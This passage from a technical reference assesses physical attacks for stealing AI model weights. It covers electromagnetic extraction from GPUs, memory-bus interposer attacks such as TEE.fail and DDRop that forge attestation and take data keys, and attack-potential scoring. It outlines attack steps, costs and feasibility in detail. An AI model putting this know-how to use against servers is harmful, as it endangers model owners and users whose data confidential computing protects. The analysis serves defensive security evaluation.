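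ModelSpy works less well on unfamiliar hardware. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of GPUs and tested it on another, average layer accuracy fell to 70.5%. It also needs training examples of the layer types it is meant to recognise. It can recover BERT, an early language model, but they left models that run across several GPUs, as the largest do, to future work.

| Work | Target | What the attack recovered | Distance |
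|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI-NN* | Microcontrollers | Weights | – |
| *BarraCUDA* | Two Jetson boards | 9,564 and 316 weights and biases | Probe at the chip or nearby components |
| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Architecture | – |
| *Kraken*, near the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | 288 weights | Probe at the chip |
| *Kraken*, at a distance | RTX 4090 | One of three weights, with seven neighbours known | 100 cm, through glass |
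| ModelSpy | Five consumer graphics cards | Architecture | Up to 6 metres |

### Why fixed embeddings protect a language model

In the Llama test, one Tensor Core instruction adds eight products before it stores the result:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The number of guesses depends on how far the attacker controls the inputs. The figures below follow from *Kraken*'s analysis for 16-bit weights.

| Control over the other seven inputs | Guesses needed |
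|---|---|
| The attacker can set them to zero | 5,106 per weight, or about 2¹² |
| The attacker can hold them constant | Up to about 2⁴⁴ per weight |
| Neither | Up to 2¹²⁸ for the group of eight |

With the other seven inputs at zero, only one weight affects the result. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, but only 5,106 of them fall within the range of the weights in Llama's first layer.

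If the attacker can only hold the other seven inputs constant, their products add up to an unknown constant that the chip stores as a 32-bit number. The attacker has to guess this constant together with the weight, a search of about 44 bits (32 + 12.3). Once seven of the weights are known, the attacker can calculate the constant, and only the 5,106 candidates for the last weight remain. The test at 100 cm started with seven weights already known.

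An attacker can choose the numbers that go into an image classifier, because those numbers come from the pixels of the image. A language model instead receives tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each one in a fixed table to get a long list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can choose the tokens but not the individual numbers in their embeddings.

To vary x₈ while holding x₁ to x₇ constant, the attacker would need many tokens whose embeddings match in the first seven values and differ in the eighth. A trained embedding table is unlikely to contain them. In later layers, the inputs also depend on the other tokens in the prompt, which makes precise control even harder.

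Horvath and colleagues therefore conclude that chosen-input attacks will not work on language models. They suggest using a laser to force the unwanted part of the sum to a constant, but doubt that this is practical. Otherwise, an attacker would have to measure the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They left such an attack to future work, and it is unclear how these circuits calculate their intermediate sums.

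### Scaling the attack to a trillion weights

Suppose a model has 10¹² weights of 8 bits each and the attacker can isolate every one. Each weight has 256 possible values, so there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ guesses to test in total. For each guess, the attacker predicts 16 register changes in each of 100,000 traces, then compares the predictions with perhaps 32 points in each trace. This takes roughly 1.2 × 10⁹ simple operations per weight and 1.2 × 10²¹ for the whole model. A thousand GPUs, each performing 10¹³ of these operations a second, would finish in about a day and a half.

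With existing software, which took five minutes per 8-bit weight in *BarraCUDA*, one machine would need about 9.5 million years. A GPU should do the arithmetic for 256 guesses in less than a second, so most of the five minutes probably went to other work, such as moving data. The estimate of a day and a half therefore assumes that an attacker can remove nearly all this overhead.

**Number of traces.** One recording of the whole model contains signals from every weight, so the attacker does not need a new set of traces for each one. But accuracy matters more than it does for a key. The 28/ρ² rule allows up to a 2.5% chance of error per byte, which would leave as many as 25 billion wrong weights in this model. Reducing the expected number of errors to about one takes roughly 121/ρ² traces, a little over four times as many. This assumes that wrong guesses have correlations close to zero, which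 is less realistic for weights than for AES keys because similar weights can produce similar bit flips.

**Amount of data.** If one pass through the model takes 20 milliseconds and the attacker records 20 billion one-byte samples a second, each trace is 400 megabytes. A set of 100,000 traces fills 40 terabytes per probe and takes about 33 minutes to record, ignoring pauses between traces. If the correlation were ten times lower, the attacker would need 10 million traces, which would fill 4 petabytes per probe and take more than two days to record.

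A determined attacker could collect that much data, but it might not contain a usable signal. No published correlation or trace count shows how well such an attack would work on a data-centre GPU. *BarraCUDA* predicts that attacks on these GPUs will cost more, because a large model can occupy all the processing blocks and the attacker may need several probes to cover them. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, so it has to run on several GPUs, each needing its own probes.

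The attacker has to keep the GPUs cool while probing them. *Kraken* warns that removing the heatsink from an RTX 4090 can easily damage the card or make it shut down. The attacker also has to align the traces, which took the *BarraCUDA* team at least a day for recordings of 15 to 40 microseconds. A 20-millisecond recording is at least 500 times as long.

If the attacker can hold the other inputs constant but cannot set them to zero, the amount of computation also becomes prohibitive. At up to 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight, the whole model needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ guesses. Checking each guess against 100,000 traces requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ predictions, which would take a thousand GPUs more than 5 million years at 10¹³ predictions a second each. An attacker who can only send ordinary prompts to a language model does not have even this much control over the inputs.

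An attacker who can place a probe on the hardware therefore has good reason to try for the data key before the weights.

### Small additions to a public model

Some developers start from a public model and adapt it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In a typical small setting, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than W. An attacker who knows the public model needs to recover only the weights in A and B.

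For a LoRA addition with a million weights, the 44-bit ceiling gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ guesses. Checking them against 100,000 traces would take the same thousand GPUs five to six years. This would be expensive, but Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker with enough computing power could manage the 44-bit search.

However, their paper does not report an attack on an actual LoRA addition. LoRA reduces the number of unknown weights but does not give the attacker more control over the inputs, so fixed embeddings remain an obstacle. If the original model is secret, the attacker still has to recover all the weights.

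### Would a confidential mode stop the leak?

None of the GPU experiments used a confidential mode. The papers do not mention one, and the Jetson boards and consumer graphics cards tested are not from Hopper or Blackwell, the generations in which NVIDIA offers confidential computing. The experiments therefore do not show how much a confidential GPU leaks.

Such a GPU would presumably leak in much the same way, because memory encryption does not hide the computation. The partial sums would still pass through the GPU's registers, and the current would still depend on them.

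Two results from other hardware support this inference. In the attack on the HiKey board described earlier, TrustZone did not protect the AES key. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) also cites an attack that recovered a model from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator with an encrypted hardware design. Encrypting a chip's design is different from encrypting its memory, so this second case supports only the general point that encryption elsewhere in a system does not hide the computation.

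A confidential mode could still make the attack harder by hiding the inputs. CPA requires known inputs, and a machine's operator should not be able to read the prompts that users send to a confidential virtual machine. The operator could get around this by becoming a customer and sending their own prompts, but a busy server often processes several users' prompts together, and the unknown ones would add noise. The published experiments avoided this problem because the researchers controlled every input in the batch.

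## Attacks on the memory bus as a cheaper physical route

An attacker with physical access to a server can target its memory bus, the set of connections between the processor and its memory modules, instead of glitching its voltage or recording its emissions. The bus is easier to reach. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel servers through the bus.

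This affects what the other attacks are worth. If several methods lead to the same secret, the cost of stealing it is that of the cheapest:

cost of the secret = min(bus attack, voltage glitch, electromagnetic attack, software attack)

Suppose a glitch attack would cost $300,000 to develop and a bus attack $20,000 (both figures are invented). A defence that doubles the cost of the glitch attack would then give the model's owner no extra protection unless the bus attack fails or cannot reach the secret.

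### From $170,000 to under $1,000

Bus attacks used to look expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) presented Membuster, an attack that recorded the memory addresses an enclave accessed. The processor encrypted the data on the bus but not the addresses, and the addresses can reveal, for example, which table entry a program looked up. Membuster could record only the accesses that missed the processor's caches and went out to memory.

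Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who developed the later attack TEE.fail, say that an estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment comes from that earlier work and is vastly too high. Their own setup cost under $1,000. They built an interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers. They also obtained much more than addresses, because the memory encryption on current servers has two weaknesses.

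### Deterministic encryption

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS. For each 16-byte block, the calculation is:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, C is the encrypted result, E is AES encryption under a secret key, and T is a secret value that depends on the block's address. For a given address, E and T are the same on every write, so the same data always gives the same encrypted result.

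Suppose a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, and an attacker on the bus sees the encrypted values B7, 3E, 3E, B7 (shortened here to one byte). The attacker can tell that the first and last answers were the same. If the attacker caused the first answer and knows it was "yes", they can work out the other three. The attack works only when a block has few possible values, because nobody could compile a dictionary of all 2¹²⁸ possible values.

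Signing software meets that condition. To sign with ECDSA, a program multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by the secret nonce k. It first prepares a table of multiples of the point, then splits k into short groups of bits and uses each group to pick a table entry. With groups of two bits, the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3. The program copies each entry it picks to the same address. Suppose the four entries encrypt there to 5A, C1, 08 and F4. An attacker who sees C1, 08, F4 knows the program picked entries 1, 2 and 3. In binary these are 01, 10 and 11, so k is 011011, or 27. A real 256-bit nonce split into groups of four bits needs 64 such lookups in a table of 16 entries.

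Careful programmers write such code so that neither its running time nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret. That protects against many software attacks, but not against this one, because the encrypted values reveal the entries. An attacker who knows k can compute the private key from a single signature.

### Missing freshness

Memory is fresh if every read returns the value most recently written. Suppose a confidential virtual machine locks an account after five wrong passwords and keeps the count in memory. The count starts at 0, and the processor writes 1 after the first wrong guess. If an attacker restores the old encrypted block, or stops the new one from arriving, the processor reads 0 again. The attacker can repeat this after every guess, so the count never reaches 5.

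An authentication code does not stop an attacker from replaying an old block of memory if the code depends only on the key, the address and the data. The old block and its old code still match, because the processor produced both.

Intel's earlier SGX design for client computers did not have these weaknesses, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version supports up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker encryption to that increase.

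### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 each exploited one weakness. Both worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use older DDR4 memory.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed traffic on the memory bus. The team compiled a dictionary of encrypted values, as in the nonce example, and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the hardware at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. With the stolen key, the team forged attestation reports that Intel's own verification library accepted. They demonstrated the consequences on four blockchain networks. They used a forged report to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the seed from which the network derives its shared secrets.

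Battering RAM used an active interposer that KU Leuven, which led the research, prices at less than €50. The interposer stays inactive until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, so that two addresses lead to the same location. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old copies. According to Intel, the attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory on Intel machines. An attacker with that access can go on to obtain the attestation keys.

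Battering RAM also broke AMD SEV-SNP. According to SecurityWeek, researchers had already defeated AMD's protection in late 2024 with BadRAM, using $10 of equipment, and Battering RAM gets past the newer defences.

Neither attack was shown to work on DDR5, the memory in newer servers, so for a few weeks owners could have hoped that upgrading would solve the problem.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap's method to DDR5. They tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 Epyc. Intel (2025) also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

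The interposer could monitor only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which makes 16 channels with DDR5, so the team would have seen only about a sixteenth of the data if the processor spread it evenly. The team therefore worked out how the processor assigns addresses to modules and changed the operating system's kernel to place the target data on the monitored channel. It also repeatedly flushed the caches so that the data crossed the bus, and paused the enclave at chosen points to synchronise it with the recording.

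These steps need full control of the host's software, which the attacker already has under a TEE's threat model. They also qualify the claim that "computer hobbyists" could carry out the attack. A hobbyist might manage the soldering, but working out the address mapping and controlling the enclave require much rarer skills.

The team's main target was the enclave that holds Intel's provisioning certification key. An attacker with this key can forge both SGX and TDX reports. The team recovered it by watching a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. They believe this was the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX system with that rating.

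Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not have stopped the attack on Secret Network, which gives all its validating machines the same master key. The team obtained that key by extracting a different private key directly from one machine's enclave, without forging a report. A model owner who sends one data key to many servers has the same problem, since an attacker can get the key by compromising any one of them.

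AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it from the bus. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The result was narrower than on Intel, as the team did not report extracting AMD's endorsement key. AMD signs attestation reports on the Secure Processor, whereas Intel signs them in an enclave on the main cores, and the enclave's data passes through ordinary memory.

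### What a forged CPU report does to a confidential GPU

TEE.fail bypassed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU or extracting its keys. A confidential GPU produces its own attestation report, but the user relies on software in the CPU's TEE to show that the GPU that produced the report is the one doing the work. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as coming from their own machine.

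They demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection. CyberInsider reports that the attack exposed users' data unencrypted.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a key server that accepted the forged CPU report would give the attacker the key to the weights, however well the GPU protected its memory. The variant that sends the data key directly to the GPU should resist this attack, because the key server would encrypt the data key for a genuine GPU and the attacker's computer could not decrypt it.

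### DDRop

TEE.fail could read from a DDR5 bus but not interfere with it. DDR5's redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's address tricks impractical. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness protection differently, by dropping writes.

A memory module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor. The interposer corrupts a write command and suppresses the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the encryption engine detects nothing.

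The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly labour. It runs at DDR5's normal speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attacker must also control the host's software, but after one visit to install the interposer, the rest of the attack runs in software. The attack does not require a bug in the victim's virtual machine.

DDRop's attack on Intel TDX takes over the page tables, which tell the processor where each of a virtual machine's addresses is in physical memory. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only the TDX module change them. DDRop gets around these protections in three steps.

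1. The attacker runs a trust domain of their own and leaves prepared data in a region of memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to turn that region into a new page table. The module writes empty entries over it, and the interposer drops these writes.
3. The processor decrypts the leftover data and treats it as valid page-table entries. The attacker's trust domain can now reach any physical address.

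De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this attack works every time, whereas a voltage glitch on an Epyc processor succeeded about once in every 500 to 800 attempts.

An attacker can read a trust domain's memory by turning on its debug setting, which is off in production. When the setting is on, the hypervisor can request the domain's memory in unencrypted form. The setting is encrypted under a key the attacker does not have, so the attacker cannot choose its value. But anything the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97%.

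The hypervisor then copies the memory, and the attacker restores the original encrypted setting. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change. On a server that loads a model through the CPU's TEE, the copy could contain the data key or any weights in memory at the time.

The attacker can also forge attestation by starting a trust domain with any program and replacing its launch measurement, a fingerprint of the domain's initial contents, with that of a trusted program. Because this domain uses the attacker's own key, the new value decrypts as intended. The TDX module then signs a genuine report containing the false measurement. A key server that relied on this measurement would release its data key to the attacker's program.

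Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode stops the attacker from altering data encrypted under another trust domain's key, and the attack on the debug setting worked only in the default mode. Forging the measurement works in both modes. Turning on integrity mode therefore makes it harder to spy on a running model, but no harder to obtain the model's key with a false report.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP than on Intel TDX. A dropped write can make a protected virtual machine continue with old data, but the researchers claim forged attestation only for TDX. Both manufacturers acknowledged the findings and said the attack was outside their threat models. A simple software patch is not feasible, and Intel had already told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update could not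 change the memory encryption in existing processors.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it. The DDRop team released the board designs, firmware and attack code, so a later attacker can skip much of the development.

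### The bus attacks compared

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Equipment | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads encrypted data | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | – |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory | SEV-SNP protection broken |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Certification key for SGX and TDX | Signing keys of a program in a confidential virtual machine |
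| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 | TDX memory in the default mode, forged reports in both modes | Old data accepted as current |

### Access, detection and reuse

All physical attacks on a victim's own server require someone to reach the machine, but the attacks differ in how long that person must stay and what else is needed. DDRop requires one short visit and administrator control of the host. The voltage glitch on AMD's Secure Processor requires wiring on the motherboard and a change to the flash chip, but no control over the host's software. An electromagnetic attack requires a probe close to the chip throughout the recording, which lasted two weeks for the iPhone key.

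The attacks also differ in how they can be detected. A glitch can stretch the server's start to 40 minutes, which an administrator can notice. The earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory, which software can measure. DDRop avoids that slowdown, and remote attestation does not report the interposer, so opening the server and looking may be the most reliable way to find it. An electromagnetic probe does not disturb the computation, but anyone walking past the open machine can easily see it.

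None of this helps against an attacker who buys a server and works on it in private. The attack's usefulness then depends on whether its result works elsewhere. A certification key taken with TEE.fail works on any computer, and so does an endorsement key taken by glitching an older Epyc. DDRop's forged reports come from the machine with the interposer, so the attacker has to keep that machine running. But one accepted report is enough to obtain a data key, which the attacker can keep after the machine is gone.

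For Intel servers, a new glitch or electromagnetic attack would therefore add little to what the bus attacks already achieve. Researchers have already extracted the key that such an attack would target, on hardware much newer than any that a published glitch has broken. Glitch and electromagnetic attacks would be worth developing mainly for an attacker who cannot control the host's software.

On AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5, the published bus attacks can expose secrets that a virtual machine keeps in memory, including a data key if the virtual machine uses one in a vulnerable way. They do not provide the endorsement key, so an attacker would still gain something new from a glitch that extracted it.

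### Why GPU memory is harder to tap

Server memory modules plug into standard sockets, so an interposer can fit between the module and the socket. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 leave no room for one, because their high-bandwidth memory sits in stacks of chips beside the processor, inside the same package. Each stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on a DDR5 module (not counting error correction). The stack's connections are far too fine and closely spaced for a hand-soldered board.

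An attacker would have to open the package and attach probes without breaking the connections, while keeping a chip that draws hundreds of watts cool enough to run. A probe on one connection would capture only one in 1,024 bits that the stack transfers, so reading whole weights would take many probes.

The difficulty is purely physical. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this memory, and Blackwell GPUs may not either, so anyone who tapped it would read the weights directly, without compiling a dictionary. For now, the host CPU offers an attacker an easier way in. If the owner closes that route by sending the data key straight to the GPU, the attacker needs the GPU's own attestation key or a way into its package. None of these bus attacks provides either, so their low prices are a poor guide to the cost of attacking such a system.

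## Rating what an attack demands in time, skill and equipment

Security evaluators use a points rating called attack potential to measure the effort an attack needs. This lets them compare attacks as different as a two-week electromagnetic recording and a circuit board that fits under a memory module. A product's result depends on its easiest attack, which is the one with the fewest points.

The method comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products. European certification bodies adapted it to chips in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, built on that text in its own document for EU certificates, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA lists the final version, dated 16 December 2025, as the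 applicable one.

### The factors and their points

Evaluators score each factor twice, once for developing the attack (identification) and once for repeating it on another copy of the product (exploitation). The table gives both scores in that order.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0 / 0; under a day 1 / 3; under a week 2 / 4; under a month 3 / 6; over a month 5 / 8; over four months 6 / 10 |
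| Expertise | Layman 0 / 0; proficient 2 / 2; expert 5 / 4; multiple experts 7 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0 / 0; restricted 2 / 2; sensitive 4 / 3; critical 6 / 5; known to only a few individuals 9 / not practical |
| Access, in copies of the product | Under 10 0 / 0; under 30 1 / 2; under 100 2 / 4; over 100 3 / 6 |
| Equipment | None 0 / 0; standard 1 / 2; specialised 3 / 4; bespoke 5 / 6; several bespoke types 7 / 8 |
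| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Elapsed time is the time an attacker would need, which may differ from the time the laboratory spent. Evaluators rarely attack one product for more than three months. They may award the points for "over four months" only if measurements support the longer estimate, for example when the number of traces needed is calculated from a measured leak.

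A proficient attacker can follow an available procedure and adjust the settings as a manual describes. An expert can also turn a newly published paper into a working attack, or invent a new attack. Evaluators assign the "multiple experts" rating only when an attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as fault injection and cryptography.

Points for knowledge depend on how closely the manufacturer guards the information, and points for access depend on how many copies of the product the attacker measures or destroys. A package that is hard to remove can add up to 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation, but only if the manufacturer claims it as part of the product's protection.

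The Joint Interpretation Library rates equipment mainly by the purchase price of each item, new or refurbished. Items up to €10,000 count as standard, those up to €200,000 as specialised and those above that as bespoke. Among the typical tools it lists, an electrical glitching workstation and a simple oscilloscope are standard. A high-end oscilloscope and a workstation for recording electromagnetic signals are specialised. A high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire the circuits inside a chip, is bespoke.

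Special samples let an evaluator load test programs or use known secrets. An attacker may be able to buy a substitute, as Roche and colleagues did when they studied a programmable smartcard before attacking Google's Titan key. If the product is sold publicly but is not publicly known to work as a substitute, evaluators award 2 points for the effort of finding it.

Evaluators can also mark a factor "not practical", meaning the attack cannot succeed in time to be useful. One such mark puts the product in the highest class, regardless of how the other factors are rated.

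### Thresholds and certification levels

Evaluators add the points for identification and exploitation and compare the total with fixed thresholds. PSA Certified, a scheme for the root of trust in chips for connected devices, uses almost the same points table. The last column follows from the limits in its attack guide, PSA Certified (2024).

| Points of the easiest attack | Attackers the product resists | Highest PSA Certified level whose limit it meets |
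|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | Level 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | Level 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | Level 4 |
| 31 and above | High | Level 4 |

A product whose easiest attack scores 22 resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential but not those with Moderate potential. Common Criteria (2022) requires resistance to attackers with Moderate potential at AVA_VAN.4, its second-highest level of vulnerability analysis, and to those with High potential at AVA_VAN.5, the highest.

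Scores from the general Common Criteria method are not comparable with these. Jeremy O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, a standards body for secure chips and TEEs, compares the two methods in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026). The general method does not separate identification from exploitation, and it awards up to 19 points for time. It rates the window of opportunity instead of the number of samples, with up to 10 points when an opportunity to attack is difficult to find.

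FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, defines four levels of physical security by the features a module must have, not by the time, skill and equipment an attack would take. Level 1 requires production-grade components, and level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. At level 3, the module must react when someone opens its covers, for example by erasing keys. Level 4 adds a protective envelope around the whole module and defences against induced faults.

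### Identifying an attack and exploiting it

Identification covers everything up to the first successful demonstration, including building the equipment, and produces a script, which is a step-by-step description of the attack. Exploitation covers what a different attacker must then do to repeat the attack with that script. The split corresponds roughly to the resources needed once and those needed for each target.

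Evaluators assume that whoever develops an attack shares everything with later attackers. The Joint Interpretation Library treats this as a worst case, because rival criminal groups might keep their methods to themselves.

Exploitation scores no points if identification has exposed a master key shared by every copy of the product. PSA Certified illustrates the effect of shared secrets with a glitch on a device's startup check. In both versions, an expert needs up to a month and specialised equipment to develop the attack, so identification scores 11 points.

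- If the glitch exposes a secret common to all devices, a layman can attack the next device in under an hour with standard equipment. Exploitation adds 2 points, for a total of 13.
- If every device needs its own glitch, exploitation takes a proficient attacker up to a day with specialised equipment. It adds 9 points, for a total of 20.

A chip vulnerable to the same glitch misses the Level 2 limit in the first case but meets it in the second.

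### Three estimated scores

The table applies the smartcard points to three attacks described earlier. The scores are this reference's estimates, not official ratings. Each cell gives the points for identification and exploitation.

| Factor | 2021 glitch on AMD's Secure Processor | *Kraken*, probe near the chip | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 / 3 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| Expertise | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 |
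| Knowledge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Access | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Equipment | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Special samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 11 / 7 | 13 / 10 | 13 / 9 |
| **Total** | **18 (Basic)** | **23 (Enhanced-Basic)** | **22 (Enhanced-Basic)** |
| Judgement that moves the score most | Whether a purchased chip is enough | Whether recovering 288 weights counts as success | Whether a purchased server is enough |
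| Score if that judgement changes | 11 (no rating) | High | 13 (no rating) |

All three columns assume that an expert took more than a month to develop the attack. If it took less than a month, each total drops by 2. Reverse engineering counts under time and expertise, so knowledge scores zero. For exploitation, the columns assume a proficient attacker with a complete script.

Attacking a new processor with the AMD glitch took about half an hour of manual work and less than six hours of automatic search, so exploitation falls in the "under a day" band. The largest uncertainty is what the attacker has to repeat. To decrypt memory on a victim's server, the attacker has to glitch that server, which gives a score of 18. If an endorsement key from a purchased chip is enough, the key works much like a shared master key, so the 7 points for exploitation are removed and the score is 11.

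The Joint Interpretation Library classes a glitching workstation as standard equipment, but PSA Certified rates glitching equipment as specialised because modern chips often monitor their voltage and clock. Using PSA Certified's rating would raise the total from 18 to 22.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used specialised equipment: a commercial probe, an amplifier and an oscilloscope that takes 20 billion samples a second. The estimate for exploitation time comes from *BarraCUDA*, the earlier attack on the same board. In that attack, recording and alignment each took about a day, and analysing 288 weights at five minutes each would take another day.

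The score of 23 applies to one layer of a small network. Evaluators must also consider how an attacker would get from a partial result to a useful one, for example from a few bytes of a key to the whole key. Nobody has shown how to do this for a large language model on a data-centre GPU. An evaluator would probably mark that attack "not practical", which means a rating of High. That rating would be based on the lack of a known method rather than on a test of the GPU, so a new method could lower it immediately.

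The score could also fall if a company sells devices that all contain the same network. An attacker could then buy one device, recover the weights from it, and have no reason to attack another, so only the 13 points for identification would remain.

DDRop gets a time rating of "under a day" because a new server needs some preparation, although installing the board takes minutes and the rest is software. As with the AMD glitch, the score depends most on whether the attacker needs the victim's machine. If the attacker can obtain the data key with a forged report from a purchased server, the score drops to 13.

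The board is hard to classify. Its parts cost far less than €10,000, which suggests standard equipment. PSA Certified lists dedicated electronic cards as specialised, which is the rating used in the table. But the guidance also says bespoke equipment may need to be specially produced, as this board did before its design was public. Rating the board as standard, specialised or bespoke gives a total of 18, 22 or 26, so the choice of category alone can move a server from Basic to Moderate.

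### How well the method suits servers

O'Donoghue argues that evaluators apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for. Smartcards often hold keys that many cards share, so losing one key is catastrophic. A TEE usually has its own key, and losing it breaks only one device, unless the attacker finds an easy way to get keys from the others. O'Donoghue also considers remote attacks on such devices far more important than physical ones.

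Unique keys offer less protection when the secret is a model, because every server that runs the model holds the same weights. One successful attack can therefore do as much damage as the loss of a smartcard's shared key, so O'Donoghue's general objection to using the smartcard rules is weaker in this case.

O'Donoghue's criticism that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts is harder to answer. His example is an attack on Qualcomm's TEE for Android phones that exploited four software vulnerabilities in a row. Each scores 6 to 8 points for identification, which would add up to 24 to 32. Evaluators instead combine the steps factor by factor, because the same expert and computer can serve all of them. If finding all four vulnerabilities took one expert more than a month with standard equipment, identification would score only 11. The method thus adds few points for having to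 complete a long chain of steps. This also keeps the total low for DDRop, which combines custom hardware with an attack on the TDX module.

The smartcard table also gives no points for reaching the product, on the assumption that the attacker has bought it and can work on it without a time limit. That assumption fits a purchased processor but not a victim's server in a guarded data centre. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers larger equipment, does include the window of opportunity. On that measure, DDRop, which needs a single short visit, should score lower than an attack that needs days of recording with a probe.

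Under Common Criteria, evaluators can ignore a tampering attack if only authorised people can reach the product. This is reasonable for a company that guards its own servers. For a TEE, it would exclude the main threat, because the operator's staff are authorised to enter the data centre and the TEE is meant to keep them out. A model owner who relies on a certificate should therefore check what it assumes about physical access before looking at its level.

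### Why the price of parts misleads

The equipment for the AMD glitch cost about $42, and the parts for a DDRop board cost $159. These are accurate prices for a small fraction of the work. A fuller calculation would be:

one-off cost = salaries + equipment + chips + failed approaches + earlier research

Salaries are usually the largest cost of an attack. DDRop has nine authors from three universities and Google, and De Meulemeester and colleagues state that their price excludes research and assembly labour. If two engineers spent six months on such a board and each cost their employer $12,000 a month (invented figures), their labour would cost $144,000, about 900 times the price of the parts. The Joint Interpretation Library estimates that even a competent laboratory using its existing tools and methods needs about three person-months to test a new chip at the highest level.

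The published price of an attack rarely includes failed approaches, and papers seldom report the boards and ideas that researchers abandoned. The Berlin team made nearly 490,000 glitch attempts on its Zen 3 processor alone. The price also leaves out earlier reverse engineering, such as the 2019 firmware analysis that the AMD glitch built on.

Chips can also be a large expense, and the points table hardly reflects it. Using fewer than ten samples adds no points, whether they are smartcards or data-centre GPUs. If a GPU cost $30,000 (an assumed price), an attacker who destroyed nine would lose $270,000 without raising the attack's rating.

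The price of parts is a much better guide, however, to what an attack demands of someone repeating published work. A later attacker who uses the Berlin team's released code, or the DDRop team's code and board designs, can skip most of the research and pay mainly for parts, a test machine and some days or weeks of skilled work.

How much time a later attacker saves depends on what the researchers released. Kondziela had a detailed paper to work from but did not recover a YubiKey's key in two weeks. A complete set of code and board files should save more time than a description, though nobody has measured the difference for these attacks.

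Points rank attacks but do not measure their cost. An attack with 22 points does not cost twice as much as one with 11. Between Membuster and TEE.fail, the estimated price of equipment for recording a memory bus fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000. That moves the equipment from specialised to standard, which lowers the total by only 4 points.

### How scores change over time

Second-hand instruments lower scores because the price bands include refurbished equipment. An oscilloscope that costs €30,000 new is specialised, but it becomes standard once a used one sells for less than €10,000. If it was the only specialised item, the attack's score falls by 4 points. The Joint Interpretation Library expects to need to revise its lists regularly as tools become cheaper and easier to get.

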